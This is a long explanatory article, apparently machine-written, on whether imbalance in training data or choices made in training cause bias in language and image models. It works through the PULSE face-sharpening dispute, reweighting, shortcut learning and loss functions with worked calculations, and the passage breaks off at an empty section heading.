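# Training-data imbalance as a cause of model bias, and whether minor biases are harmless quirks of style

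## What imbalance, bias and style mean in a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train it to make these estimates using an enormous collection of text, which is uneven. It contains far more web pages than encyclopedia articles and more English than any other language, and most occupations appear more often with "he" than with "she". What models write is also uneven. Researchers disagree about how directly the training text causes this unevenness and how much of it matters.

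Two studies from 2026 measured very different cases. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories, with no further instructions, and found the name Elias in 26.5% of them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit, a test that compares two cases differing in a single feature. They gave fourteen models pairs of job applications that were identical except for a name typical of Black or of White Americans. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced the White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often, while models released since 2024 either showed no reliable gap or advanced the Black-coded names 0.4 to 3.0 points more often.

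Both results are skews, meaning measured gaps between how often a model produces something and a stated reference rate. In the hiring test, the reference is the rate for the other half of each pair. For Elias, it can be the rate in published fiction, where Hamilton and Mimno counted the name 2.7 times per million words, compared with 2,428 in the generated stories. The size of a skew is a poor guide to whether it matters. The name is about 900 times as common in the generated stories, but it is hard to identify anyone this harms, while the hiring gap of two or three points could decide who gets an interview.

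### From text to probabilities

Developers train a model in stages, and pre-training is the first and by far the largest. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

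This penalty pushes the model to reproduce the proportions of its corpus. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" come before "she" 80 times and before "he" 20 times, and nothing else in the text helps predict which comes next. A model that gives "she" a probability of q pays an average penalty of −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.8, the same proportion as in the corpus. Real models only approximate this optimum, but pre-training pulls them towards it. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but is not yet very good at following instructions.

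Post-training is the later stages of training, which turn the base model into an assistant. Practice varies between companies, and most publish little about it. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its training data and intermediate versions are public. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed its 7-billion-parameter version through three post-training stages. The developers first trained the base model on about 2.1 million instructions with example responses. They then trained it on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They used tasks whose results a program can check.

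Many developers also use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. People, or models standing in for them, choose between two answers to the same request. Developers train the reward model on these choices so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one the judges would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's preference stage instead uses direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the compared pairs without a separate scorer. With either method, the language model can pick up a preference that the judges share, even if nobody wrote it down as a rule.

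The model outputs only probabilities, so software has to pick each token. Usually it adjusts the probabilities with a setting called temperature, then draws at random in proportion to them. At a temperature of 1, the nurse in the example is "she" in 80% of draws. At 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales, which turns 80 to 20 into 94 to 6. At zero, it always takes the most likely token, so the nurse is always "she". (Gao, Jiang and Yan ran their audit at zero, so they saw only each model's most likely answer.) Sharpening is any step that makes common outputs more common than they were in the data. Because of it, a model could match its corpus perfectly and still write text that is more lopsided than the corpus.

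### Four kinds of imbalance

In machine learning generally, imbalance most often means that some categories have too few examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives fraud detection and rare diseases as typical cases. Fraud records contain few frauds, so a model trained on them tends to miss frauds. Language models need a broader definition, so training-data imbalance here means that some sources, styles, groups or answers appear much more often than others, relative to a stated reference. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes imbalance from lack of diversity (too little meaningful variation) and from social bias, but acknowledges that the three overlap.

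The most obvious imbalance is in where the text comes from. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 Mix, a collection of about 6 trillion tokens. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives Common Crawl's share of the mix as 76.1%. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and its November 2026 release alone contains 2.2 billion of them. Scientific PDFs supply another 13.6% of the mix and computer code 6.89%. The small remainder includes Wikipedia, at 0.04% of the mix, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trains other models on the same corpus.

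These shares partly reflect the developers' decisions. The developers started from a pool of about 9 trillion tokens that held 137 billion tokens of code, and the final mix holds 409 billion, so they must have used much of the code more than once. They also cut the web text from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. Code is therefore over-represented in Dolma 3 Mix relative to the pool, and web text is under-represented. If the reference is instead an equal share for every source, web text is heavily over-represented. Neither reference is the correct one, so anyone who claims an imbalance has to specify the reference they are using.

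Language imbalance is severe and easy to measure. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) note in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that non-English text makes up less than 2% of the original Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. By comparison, W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technologies websites use, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it knew. Share of sites is not the same as share of text, but the gap looks too wide for that difference to explain it. Common Crawl refers to an "overrepresentation of English-language content" in its archive, and in December 2024 it began a project to recruit help from speakers of other languages.

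Styles are harder to count because web pages aren't labeled by tone, but genre gives a rough idea. Hamilton and Mimno count about 33 million documents marked as literature among the roughly 3.89 billion in Olmo 3's pre-training data, which is under 1%. Wu gives Wikipedia's encyclopedic tone as an example of an overrepresented style. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Dolma 3 Mix, so if encyclopedic prose is common there, most of it must come from other sites.

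The most detailed count of imbalance between groups of people concerns gender and work. Thaler and colleagues took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words, such as "he" and "her", in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female, and the most female was homemaker, at 84.8%. Women were scarcer in these sentences than in the American workforce, so the corpus under-represents women as well as reproducing the division of labour between men and women. The method is crude, since it covers only two genders and counts people only when a gendered word refers to them, but crude counting is hard to avoid with three trillion tokens.

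The last kind of imbalance is in answers or labels, and in language models it arises mostly in post-training. Wu observes that collections of example instructions contain too many popular tasks and too few that call for complex reasoning. In preference data, each item pairs an answer to imitate with an answer to avoid. Thaler and colleagues examined UltraFeedback, a preference collection used for an earlier Olmo model, and found that male words outnumbered female ones in both kinds of answer. The average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training works on the contrast within each pair, and the accepted answers leaned less male than the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues think this may have pushed the model towards writing about women more often, the opposite of what a word count of the accepted answers alone would suggest.

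### Bias, and the standard behind it

The word "bias" implies criticism in ordinary speech but not necessarily in statistics. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, argue that shifting between these senses has hampered discussion of which biases need a response. They count some algorithmic biases as neutral or unobjectionable. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, similarly define bias as systematic deviation from a norm or standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The deviation can be in an algorithm's outputs, its performance or its effects on people. A claim that a model is biased is therefore incomplete unless the standard is specified.

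*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) uses a die weighted to land on six to show that the same bias can be unfair in one setting and harmless in another. A gambler who secretly uses the die cheats the other players, but pupils wrong nobody by using it if their teacher has promised better grades for rolling more sixes by any method. Emory and Grossman also say that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That seems too strong if statistical bias means a departure from the recorded data. Fazelpour and Danks describe a university where racism holds some students back. A model that accurately predicts those students' poor results has no statistical bias in this sense, but a university that used the predictions to ration places would compound the injustice.

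The nurse example shows how much a judgment of bias can depend on the standard chosen. Suppose a model writes many stories about nurses, and 80% of the nurses are women. Suppose also that women make up 90% of the nursing workforce and 80% of the nurses in the model's corpus (both round figures for illustration).

| Standard | Women under the standard | Women in the model's stories | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
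| Workforce | 90% | 80% | 10 points too few women |
| Parity between the sexes | 50% | 80% | 30 points too many women |
| Training corpus | 80% | 80% | None |

The stories are the same in every row, but the model under-represents women relative to the workforce, stereotypes nursing as women's work relative to parity, and is unbiased relative to its corpus. The right comparison depends on the use. A planner who wants a realistic imaginary hospital needs the workforce figure, whereas the publisher of a children's book about jobs may well prefer parity. Anyone who wants to know whether training has distorted the data needs the corpus figure.

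Thaler and colleagues scored each sector of the economy by its distance from an even split, so that 0 means as many women as men and 0.5 means one sex only. Healthcare support scored 0.01 in Dolma, near parity, although women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States. This suggests that women are missing from the text. After preference training, the sector's score rose to 0.37, in a model that over-represented women in most occupations. The model was then much worse measured against parity, but may have improved measured against the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues, who compare Olmo 3's stories with American labour statistics for 2025, describe those figures as a reference point, not a target.

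Some biases are plainly harmful because they misrepresent the world, treat people unfairly or corrupt a decision. A stylistic quirk is a recurring feature of form, such as a favourite word, name, layout or tone, that nobody chose. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) mentions the intensifier "profoundly" and sentences built on the pattern "It's not X, it's Y", along with recurring names. A quirk can be a bias under the neutral definition, since models' use of the name Elias, for example, departs systematically from the habits of published novelists. Calling it a quirk also implies that the departure concerns only form, which people dispute.

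### The two questions

One question is how much of the skew in a model's output comes from imbalance in the data, and how much from the choices developers make in training. One view is that the data causes most of it, because pre-training pulls a model towards the proportions of its corpus and later stages leave many of the learned associations in place. The opposing view is that post-training and sampling can enlarge a slight imbalance, or create or reverse a skew, so counts from the corpus predict the output badly.

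Many researchers and users would say that a small skew can often be dismissed as a habit of style, because a repeated name or frequent bullet points don't misinform anyone or cause anyone to lose a job. A common reply is that a skew too slight to notice in one answer may matter when a single model gives millions of answers, or when its users begin to write and think more alike, an effect known as homogenization. A more basic objection is that style and substance can't be neatly separated, because a name or a dialect is part of a text's style and also evidence of who a person is.

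## The case that imbalanced data is the main cause

The view that skewed data is the main cause of skewed output reached a wide audience in 2020, through a dispute over an image tool. Researchers at Duke University had published PULSE, which turns a small, blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. That June, a Twitter user gave it a blurred portrait of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. Other people found the same pattern. Khari Johnson, in VentureBeat, described outputs that showed Muhammad Ali as white and Samuel L. Jackson with blond hair.

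### The PULSE dispute

PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) turns a blurred image of a face into a sharp one. It cannot recover the original face, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels, so it searches for one of them. The search starts with a face from StyleGAN, a separate program that generates photographs of imaginary people. PULSE shrinks that face, compares it with the blurred input, adjusts the numbers from which StyleGAN built the face, and tries again, for 100 steps. PULSE itself involves no training, so it depends on the faces that StyleGAN can produce. StyleGAN was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers labeled a random 1,000 of these photographs and judged 69% of the faces to be white and 4% to be Black.

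Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed this collection. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote on Twitter, and he predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on photographs from Senegal. *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (Andrey Kurenkov, The Gradient, 2020) collects the exchange that followed. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and several others objected that data is only one source of harm. LeCun replied that he had never called it the only one, and he listed five causes of social bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the quantity that training minimizes) and the way people deploy the system. He maintained that PULSE's bias came from the data.

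LeCun still put data first because of a change in how systems get their features, the properties of an input on which a model bases its output. He argued that seven years earlier, engineers designed most features by hand, and their choices were a primary cause of bias. Deep learning systems learn their own features from raw pixels or text, which leaves designers fewer places to introduce a bias. He added that choosing one general-purpose network over another would not tilt a system towards people of certain types. The argument also applies well to language models, whose developers don't hand-pick features either. But it covers only features and architecture, and doesn't rule out the objective function or deployment, which are also on LeCun's list.

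LeCun's remedy was to equalize how often each category appears during training, so that the network has to learn the features that matter for all of them. By 2025 he was instead arguing that people need a wide choice of AI assistants, because he thought nobody could eliminate bias from an AI system, any more than from a newspaper (*Chief AI scientist at Meta visits Penn for AI Month fireside chat*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2025).

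*AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance on language models (updated 13 March 2026), attributes bias mainly to imbalanced data. It traces skewed associations to corpora in which some demographic groups appear more often than others, and a preference for particular cultural viewpoints to the dominance of text from certain regions. It also mentions architecture, but mainly because modern models represent a word differently in each context, which makes bias harder to detect. It lists further training as one remedy and reports that as few as 30,000 examples from under-represented groups can reduce bias scores significantly.

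### Retraining on different faces

If the data caused PULSE's errors, changing the data should change them. DeepLearning.AI, a company that teaches AI courses, reported in *Image Resolution in Black and White* that PULSE's developers had already trained the system on more diverse faces, and that its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%.

In a different test, Menon and colleagues ran PULSE unchanged on photographs from FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups, and recorded how often it found any face that matched the input when shrunk. The rate ranged from 79.2% for Black faces to 90.2% for Latino or Hispanic faces. A white face returned for a Black person would count as a success, so these figures don't measure racial accuracy. The rate for white faces was 83.4%, lower than for most other groups, and the researchers concluded that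 failed searches were not the main problem. Changing which region of StyleGAN's possible inputs PULSE searched made no difference, nor did starting the search from many random points.

That left StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cite Salminen and colleagues, who found that 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. The white share is close to the 69% that Maluleke and colleagues found in the training photographs, although the two teams used different categories. This supports LeCun's explanation, but only by elimination.

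Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, came closer to testing the Senegal prediction, using cats and dogs. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then used PULSE with it to sharpen images of 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions in the training data, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and one of 500 cats into a dog. The search procedure was the same in both runs, so the direction of the error must have come from the data.

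The results for human faces are less clear-cut. In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained PULSE's generator and four other sharpening methods twice, once on FairFace and once on a subset that was more than 80% white. They tested every version on the same 1,400 faces, 200 from each of seven groups, and used a classifier to check whether the sharpened face belonged to the same group as the original.

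| Method | Wrong group after training on mostly white faces | Wrong group after training on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel with fairness measures | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models | 68% | 36% |

Balanced data helped every method and nearly halved the errors of the diffusion models in the last row. It did much less for PULSE, the tool that started the argument. When Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave PULSE images too blurred to contain any sign of race, the version trained on mostly white faces returned white faces almost every time. The version trained on balanced data returned no white faces, but the classifier labelled almost all of its faces Southeast Asian or Latino. The balanced set was also larger, with about 87,000 photographs compared with 20,000 in the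 skewed set, so some of the improvement may have come from its size.

### Copying the data's proportions

Imbalance can affect a model's output in at least three ways: the model may copy the data's proportions, learn rare cases badly, or rely on a shortcut that works only for common cases. Copying follows directly from cross-entropy loss, the penalty used in pre-training. In the nurse example, where the corpus share of "she" was 80%, the slope of the average penalty is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), where q is the model's probability for "she". The slope is zero only at q = 0.8, where the penalty is 0.500 using natural logarithms. The penalty would be 0.693 for an even-handed model with q = 0.5, and 0.640 for a model that exaggerated the pattern with q = 0.95. Training therefore discourages both evening out the data's proportions and exaggerating them.

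The same holds for any number of possible next words. Let pᵢ be the share of cases in which word i comes next in the data, and let qᵢ be the model's probability for it. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between model and data. It is never negative and is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Jalal and colleagues proved a similar result for image reconstruction, where a loss of this type is lowest exactly when each group's share of the outputs for a given blurred image matches its true share for that image.

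These are conditional shares, meaning shares among cases with the same context. If a story has already called the nurse "Mr Lopez", the 80% figure hardly matters. The proportions in the data matter most when the context leaves the answer open. Jalal and colleagues illustrate this with a blurred animal from a population of 80% dogs and 20% cats. Suppose the image is so poor that even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a blur shows a dog is

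(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

A model that had copied its data perfectly would turn this cat-like blur into a dog two times out of three. (A program designed to always pick the likelier animal would never produce a cat.) Short prompts to a language model also leave a lot open. A request for a story about a nurse contains no evidence of the nurse's sex, so the model must rely mostly on how people usually write about nurses.

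Maluleke and colleagues tested whether image generators copy the proportions of their training data. They trained face generators on sets of 12,000 photographs in which Black people made up 20%, 50% or 80% and white people the rest. Crowd workers labelled samples of the generated faces, and each training share fell within the margin of error of the output share. These generators learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs, so models can reproduce the proportions of their data even without a cross-entropy loss. The result held only without truncation, a common setting that makes images look better but less varied.

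If a model only copied its training data, its output would be about as skewed as the data. Copying therefore doesn't explain well why the name Elias is about 900 times as common in generated stories as in published fiction, unless the name is also far more common in the training text than in published fiction.

### Where a network stores word frequency

Researchers can identify which part of some language models reflects the proportions of the training corpus. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) examines the prediction head in two older models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The prediction head is the final block of the network, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each word.

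In GPT-2, the internal state at each position is a list of numbers, or vector. The prediction head rescales this vector and adds another one, b, which stays the same whatever the text. (Engineers call b a bias, in a purely technical sense.) Each word in the vocabulary also has its own vector. The head multiplies the adjusted state by that vector, number by number, and adds up the results to get the word's score. If z is the rescaled state and wᵢ is the vector for word i, then

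scoreᵢ = (z + b) · wᵢ = z · wᵢ + b · wᵢ.

Only the first term depends on the context, so the second gives each word the same advantage or handicap in every sentence the model writes. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this fixed term closely followed word frequency in the training corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in the smallest GPT-2. A value of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical.

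The researchers then deleted the fixed term b. This made common words less likely and rare words more likely, which moved the predictions towards giving every word the same chance. In the smallest GPT-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the corpus's word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. The stored frequencies also changed with new data. After the researchers trained the model further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between b and word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

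In the two largest versions of GPT-2, deleting the vector b raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17. Those models had matched the corpus just as closely before the deletion, so they presumably hold most of the frequency information elsewhere. Today's models are far larger still, and it would be a mistake to expect deleting a single vector to remove their skews. The experiment also concerns overall word frequency, a much simpler pattern than the association between nurses and women.

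### Weak learning of rare cases

Copying concerns how often something appears in the output. Imbalance can also make a model worse at handling rare cases when they do come up. Suppose a group makes up a share w of the training examples. Training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so the group contributes w times its own average loss. With a majority of 95% and a minority of 5%, the total is

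L = 0.95 × L(majority) + 0.05 × L(minority).

Lowering the majority's loss by 0.01 lowers the total loss by 0.0095, while the same improvement for the minority lowers it by only 0.0005, so the majority's improvement counts 19 times as much. Training will therefore favour a change that helps the majority a little and hurts the minority, unless the harm to the minority is at least 19 times as large as the benefit to the majority.

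This matters only when the two groups compete. A model with enough capacity and training could learn both well, and the weights would then make little difference. But rare groups are also at a disadvantage because they supply less evidence. In 10,000 examples, a 5% minority has 500 and the majority has 9,500. Random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so whatever the model estimates for the minority alone will be about 4.4 times as noisy as its estimates for the majority.

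The face experiments give this mixed support. When Laszkiewicz and colleagues trained on mostly white faces, error rates were highest for Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two rarest groups in the data. Maluleke and colleagues asked people to judge the quality of generated faces. White faces looked better when they came from generators trained on more white people, but the quality of Black faces stayed about the same whether Black people made up 20% or 80% of the data. Even the 20% share was 2,400 photographs, which may have been enough.

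Rare words are the clearest case in language. A few words make up a large part of any text, while most of the vocabulary hardly ever appears. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) argues that rare words therefore receive far less of the signal that adjusts a model during training. It cites earlier findings that the vectors for rare words cluster together regardless of meaning. To counter this, the researchers applied part of each word's adjustment to words that play similar grammatical roles, so training on common verbs could also improve how the model handled rare ones. This improved performance on rare words in a small English model. Because the corpus stayed the same, the experiment suggests that imbalance caused the weakness but also that developers can reduce it without collecting different data.

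### Shortcuts that fail on the minority

A model can also perform well on most of its data for the wrong reason. If an easily learned feature usually accompanies the right answer, training may reward the model for using that feature instead of the one that determines the answer.

Imagine a program that labels short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Its training data contains 1,000 of each, but 900 of the surgeons are men and 900 of the nurses are women. The program can use the pronoun, treating "he" as a sign of a surgeon and "she" as a sign of a nurse. It can also use the description of the person's duties. Biographies describe duties in many ways, so suppose the description identifies the right job only 85% of the time.

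| Group | Biographies | Correct using the pronoun | Correct using the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 900 | 900 | 765 |
| Female surgeons | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Female nurses | 900 | 900 | 765 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 0 | 85 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,700 |

The pronoun is right 90% of the time and the duties 85%, so a program that could use only one clue would do better overall with the pronoun, but it would mislabel every female surgeon. Combining the two clues does not solve this. In the training data, "she" makes nurse nine times as likely as surgeon, while duties that sound like a surgeon's make surgeon 5.67 times as likely as nurse (85 divided by 15). If the two clues are independent within each job, a woman whose duties sound like a surgeon's has a 39% chance of being a surgeon (odds of 5.67 to 9), so the program still labels her a nurse.

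The program learned to associate women with nursing from its data, and the rule it follows is the most accurate one available for that data. If half the people in each job had been women, the pronoun would have carried no information about the job, and the program would have had to rely on duties. It would then have been right about 85% of the biographies in every group.

Models can also use word frequency as a shortcut. The Cambridge and Göttingen researchers used a test in which a model sees two nearly identical sentences and should give the grammatical one a higher probability. One pair is "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". In their training data, "known" is more than eight times as common as "replied", so a model that only preferred common words would choose correctly. That preference would mislead it whenever the grammatical sentence contained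 the rarer word.

The researchers measured how much models relied on frequency by comparing their performance on two sets of sentence pairs, one in which frequency most favoured the grammatical sentence and one in which it most favoured the ungrammatical sentence. A model that judged only the grammar would do about equally well on both. They trained three standard types of model on about 10 million words and found gaps of up to 13.7 percentage points between the two sets. Ten million words is tiny by current standards, and models that have seen rare words more often may rely less on frequency. Still, the experiment shows that models can use frequency in their training data to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

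### What reweighting can repair

LeCun's proposal to equalize categories has a simple mathematical form. If group g makes up a share w of the examples, developers can multiply the loss on each of its examples by 1/w. The group's contribution to the total then becomes

w × (1/w) × L(g) = L(g),

and every group counts equally. With 95% and 5%, the weights are about 1.05 and 20, which exactly cancels the majority's 19-to-1 advantage. Showing the model examples from each group equally often has the same effect on average.

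Reweighting can also correct copied proportions. For the nurse, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "she" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "he". The penalty becomes −log q − log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. Developers have to choose the target, and parity is only one option. To match a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women, they would divide each target share by its share in the data, which gives weights of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for "she" and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for "he".

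Whether rebalancing removes a shortcut depends on which categories developers equalize. In the biographies, the imbalance is in the combinations of job and sex. Equalizing jobs or sexes alone would change nothing, because the data already contain as many surgeons as nurses and as many men as women. Male surgeons make up 45% of the data and female surgeons 5%, so their weights would be about 2.2 and 20, and female and male nurses would get the same two weights. With these weights, the pronoun rule scores 50%, no better than guessing, and using the duties scores 85%. Developers who had not thought of the pronoun as a possible shortcut would have no reason to equalize these combinations.

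Reweighting cannot add information. Giving one biography of a female surgeon twenty times the weight provides less information than twenty different biographies would, and it also gives any error or stereotype in that biography twenty times the influence. Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that correcting for imbalance can do harm when a model has learned rare cases badly. Kobayashi and colleagues liken deleting or shrinking b, the vector that favours common words, to a standard correction for imbalanced categories. Halving b in one of the larger versions made the text more varied with almost no loss of quality. In the smallest version, cutting b by 40% lowered a score for resemblance to human writing from 0.85 to 0.18. The researchers attribute this drop to the small model's inaccurate predictions of rare words, which damaged the text when those words were made more likely.

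Developers also need to know which group each example belongs to. Jalal and colleagues proved that, for any fixed set of non-overlapping groups, a suitable method with the right weights can reconstruct members of every group correctly at the same rate. They also proved that no method can do this for two different groupings at once if the blurred images do not fully distinguish the subgroups. In that case, a method cannot have equal rates for white and Asian people and also for white, South Asian and East Asian people. Equal rates also do not guarantee that the images are equally good.

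Labelling is even harder for text. A single sentence can involve a job, a sex, a nationality and a dialect, and hardly any of the trillions of tokens in a pre-training corpus are labelled for these. Developers can still easily adjust the shares of large sources, as Olmo 3's developers did when they increased the share of code.

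## The case that training choices amplify or create bias

Most of LeCun's critics accepted that skewed data produces skewed output, but they argued for looking beyond the data for causes. When LeCun proposed equalizing the categories during training, Alex Rubinsteyn replied on Twitter that this was "also an algorithmic choice". Timnit Gebru said, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial on fairness that she and a colleague had given at a computer-vision conference.

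The Gradient also collected replies from Yoav Goldberg and Charles Isbell. Goldberg argued that some systems are biased whatever their data, that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that systems often amplify a slight bias. Isbell thought that blaming the data excused designers from examining their own assumptions. He also saw a drawback in learned features, which LeCun had counted as an advantage. If a system learns everything from its data, he argued, developers can only teach it about a subject by finding perfect data.

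*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) criticizes the phrase "data is biased" because it treats data as a fixed object and hides the human decisions that produced it. The paper adds that choices made after data collection, from defining the model to designing the user interface, can also cause harm.

### Who bears the errors

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, starts from the widely accepted view that the choice of architecture, loss function and training settings affects how accurate a model is on new examples. She argues that the same choices also affect which examples the model gets wrong. Most real data has a long tail of rare features, and a developer can improve a model's average performance while the model gets worse on examples with those features.

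Her best evidence comes from changes that leave the dataset as it is. Developers often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, by deleting some of its connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Hooker and her colleagues found that compression preserved performance on the most frequent features but reduced it on rare ones, including features linked to gender and age. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whom she cites, found that privacy methods that limit each example's influence on a model and add random noise reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. The length of training also matters, because models learn rare and difficult cases late, so stopping early leaves more of them unlearned.

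Hooker also doubts that developers can usually find and label the groups they would need to rebalance. Even when developers have labels for race or gender, a model can use other features that stand in for them. Racial categories also vary between datasets, and many people find questions about race or gender intrusive. Changing the model can be easier. For example, developers can compare a compressed model with the original and inspect the examples on which the two disagree. This finds many of the difficult cases without group labels. Still, she describes the overall harm as a product of data and design together.

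A recent example seems to support her, though the bias may still have come from data. *Bias in the Machine* (Arriagada-Bruneau, 2026) describes a study by Degelin and colleagues of a system, built on Google's BERT, that recommends research grants. The system remained biased against Black researchers even when the team balanced the datasets and removed explicit signs of identity. But BERT had already learned from a large body of text that nobody had balanced. To rule out data as the cause, the team would have needed to balance that text too.

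### Where a bias sits and who is responsible

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, thinks that people in this dispute often confuse where a bias sits in a system with who is to blame for it. A bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or put it to use. Finding the bias in the data doesn't show that the people who collected it were careless, and a programmer's good intentions don't show that the model is unbiased.

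Stinson's simplest example involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then took too long to hire enough teachers. Children at the end of the alphabet waited an extra two weeks for classes, and most of those whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. (In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.) The list of names was accurate, so the bias came from the alphabetical rule, although it is hard to say whether anyone should have foreseen it.

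The British exam grades of 2020 are a more serious case. Officials cancelled the final exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. It tied each school's results closely to the school's past record. A student at a school that had never produced an A* could not receive one, however good their work was. Stinson thinks the exam records were reasonably complete and sensible to consult, and so blames the way the model applied a school's history to individual students.

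Neither example refutes LeCun, because people wrote the Toronto rule and the limits on grades by hand, and LeCun was talking about networks that learn their own features. A better test is k-means, a standard machine-learning method that Stinson also discusses. It sorts points into k clusters by placing k centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre.

Suppose 500 people stand at position 0 on a line, another 500 at position 10, and a separate group of 10 people at position 30. K-means places centres to minimise the total squared distance from each person to the nearest centre. With centres at 0 and 10, the total is 10 × 20² = 4,000. With centres at 5 and 30, it is 1,000 × 5² = 25,000. The first total is smaller, so the small group gets no centre of its own. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective so that each of two such groups received its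 own cluster, with no change to the data. The result depends on the imbalance as well as the objective. If the group at 30 also had 1,000 members, the total for the first arrangement would be 400,000, and ordinary k-means would give that group its own centre.

### Mean, median and majority

In the 2020 dispute, El Mahdi El Mhamdi gave an example of how the choice of loss function could change a model's output. He imagined training a face-sharpening system on the whole American population. With an L2 loss, which penalizes the square of each error, he predicted that almost everyone would look white. With an L1 loss, which penalizes the absolute size of each error, "more people might look black".

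A small calculation can test this. Suppose that 70% of the training examples that fit a certain blurred image have the value 1, for the majority, and 30% have the value 0. The model has to answer with a single number, m. Its average squared error is

0.7(1 − m)² + 0.3m²,

which is lowest at m = 0.7, the mean. Its average absolute error is

0.7(1 − m) + 0.3m = 0.7 − 0.4m,

which keeps falling until m = 1, the median.

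El Mhamdi was right that the loss matters, but the effect is the opposite of what he predicted. On the same data, the L1 loss gives 1, which removes the minority completely, while the L2 loss gives 0.7, which leaves a 30% trace of the minority in every answer. His prediction could still hold under extra assumptions, for instance if viewers saw every blended face as white. The L1 loss would then produce more recognizably Black faces, because it would give an unblended Black face whenever the blurred image favoured one.

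Language models avoid both outcomes in pre-training because cross-entropy leads them to copy the 70/30 split. The problem returns if developers select or reward models for accuracy alone. When 70% of cases have one answer and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a model that always gives the majority answer is right 70% of the time, while one that samples in the correct proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Stinson uses mean accuracy as an example of a goal that researchers treat as neutral although it favours the majority.

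### Weight decay and rare words

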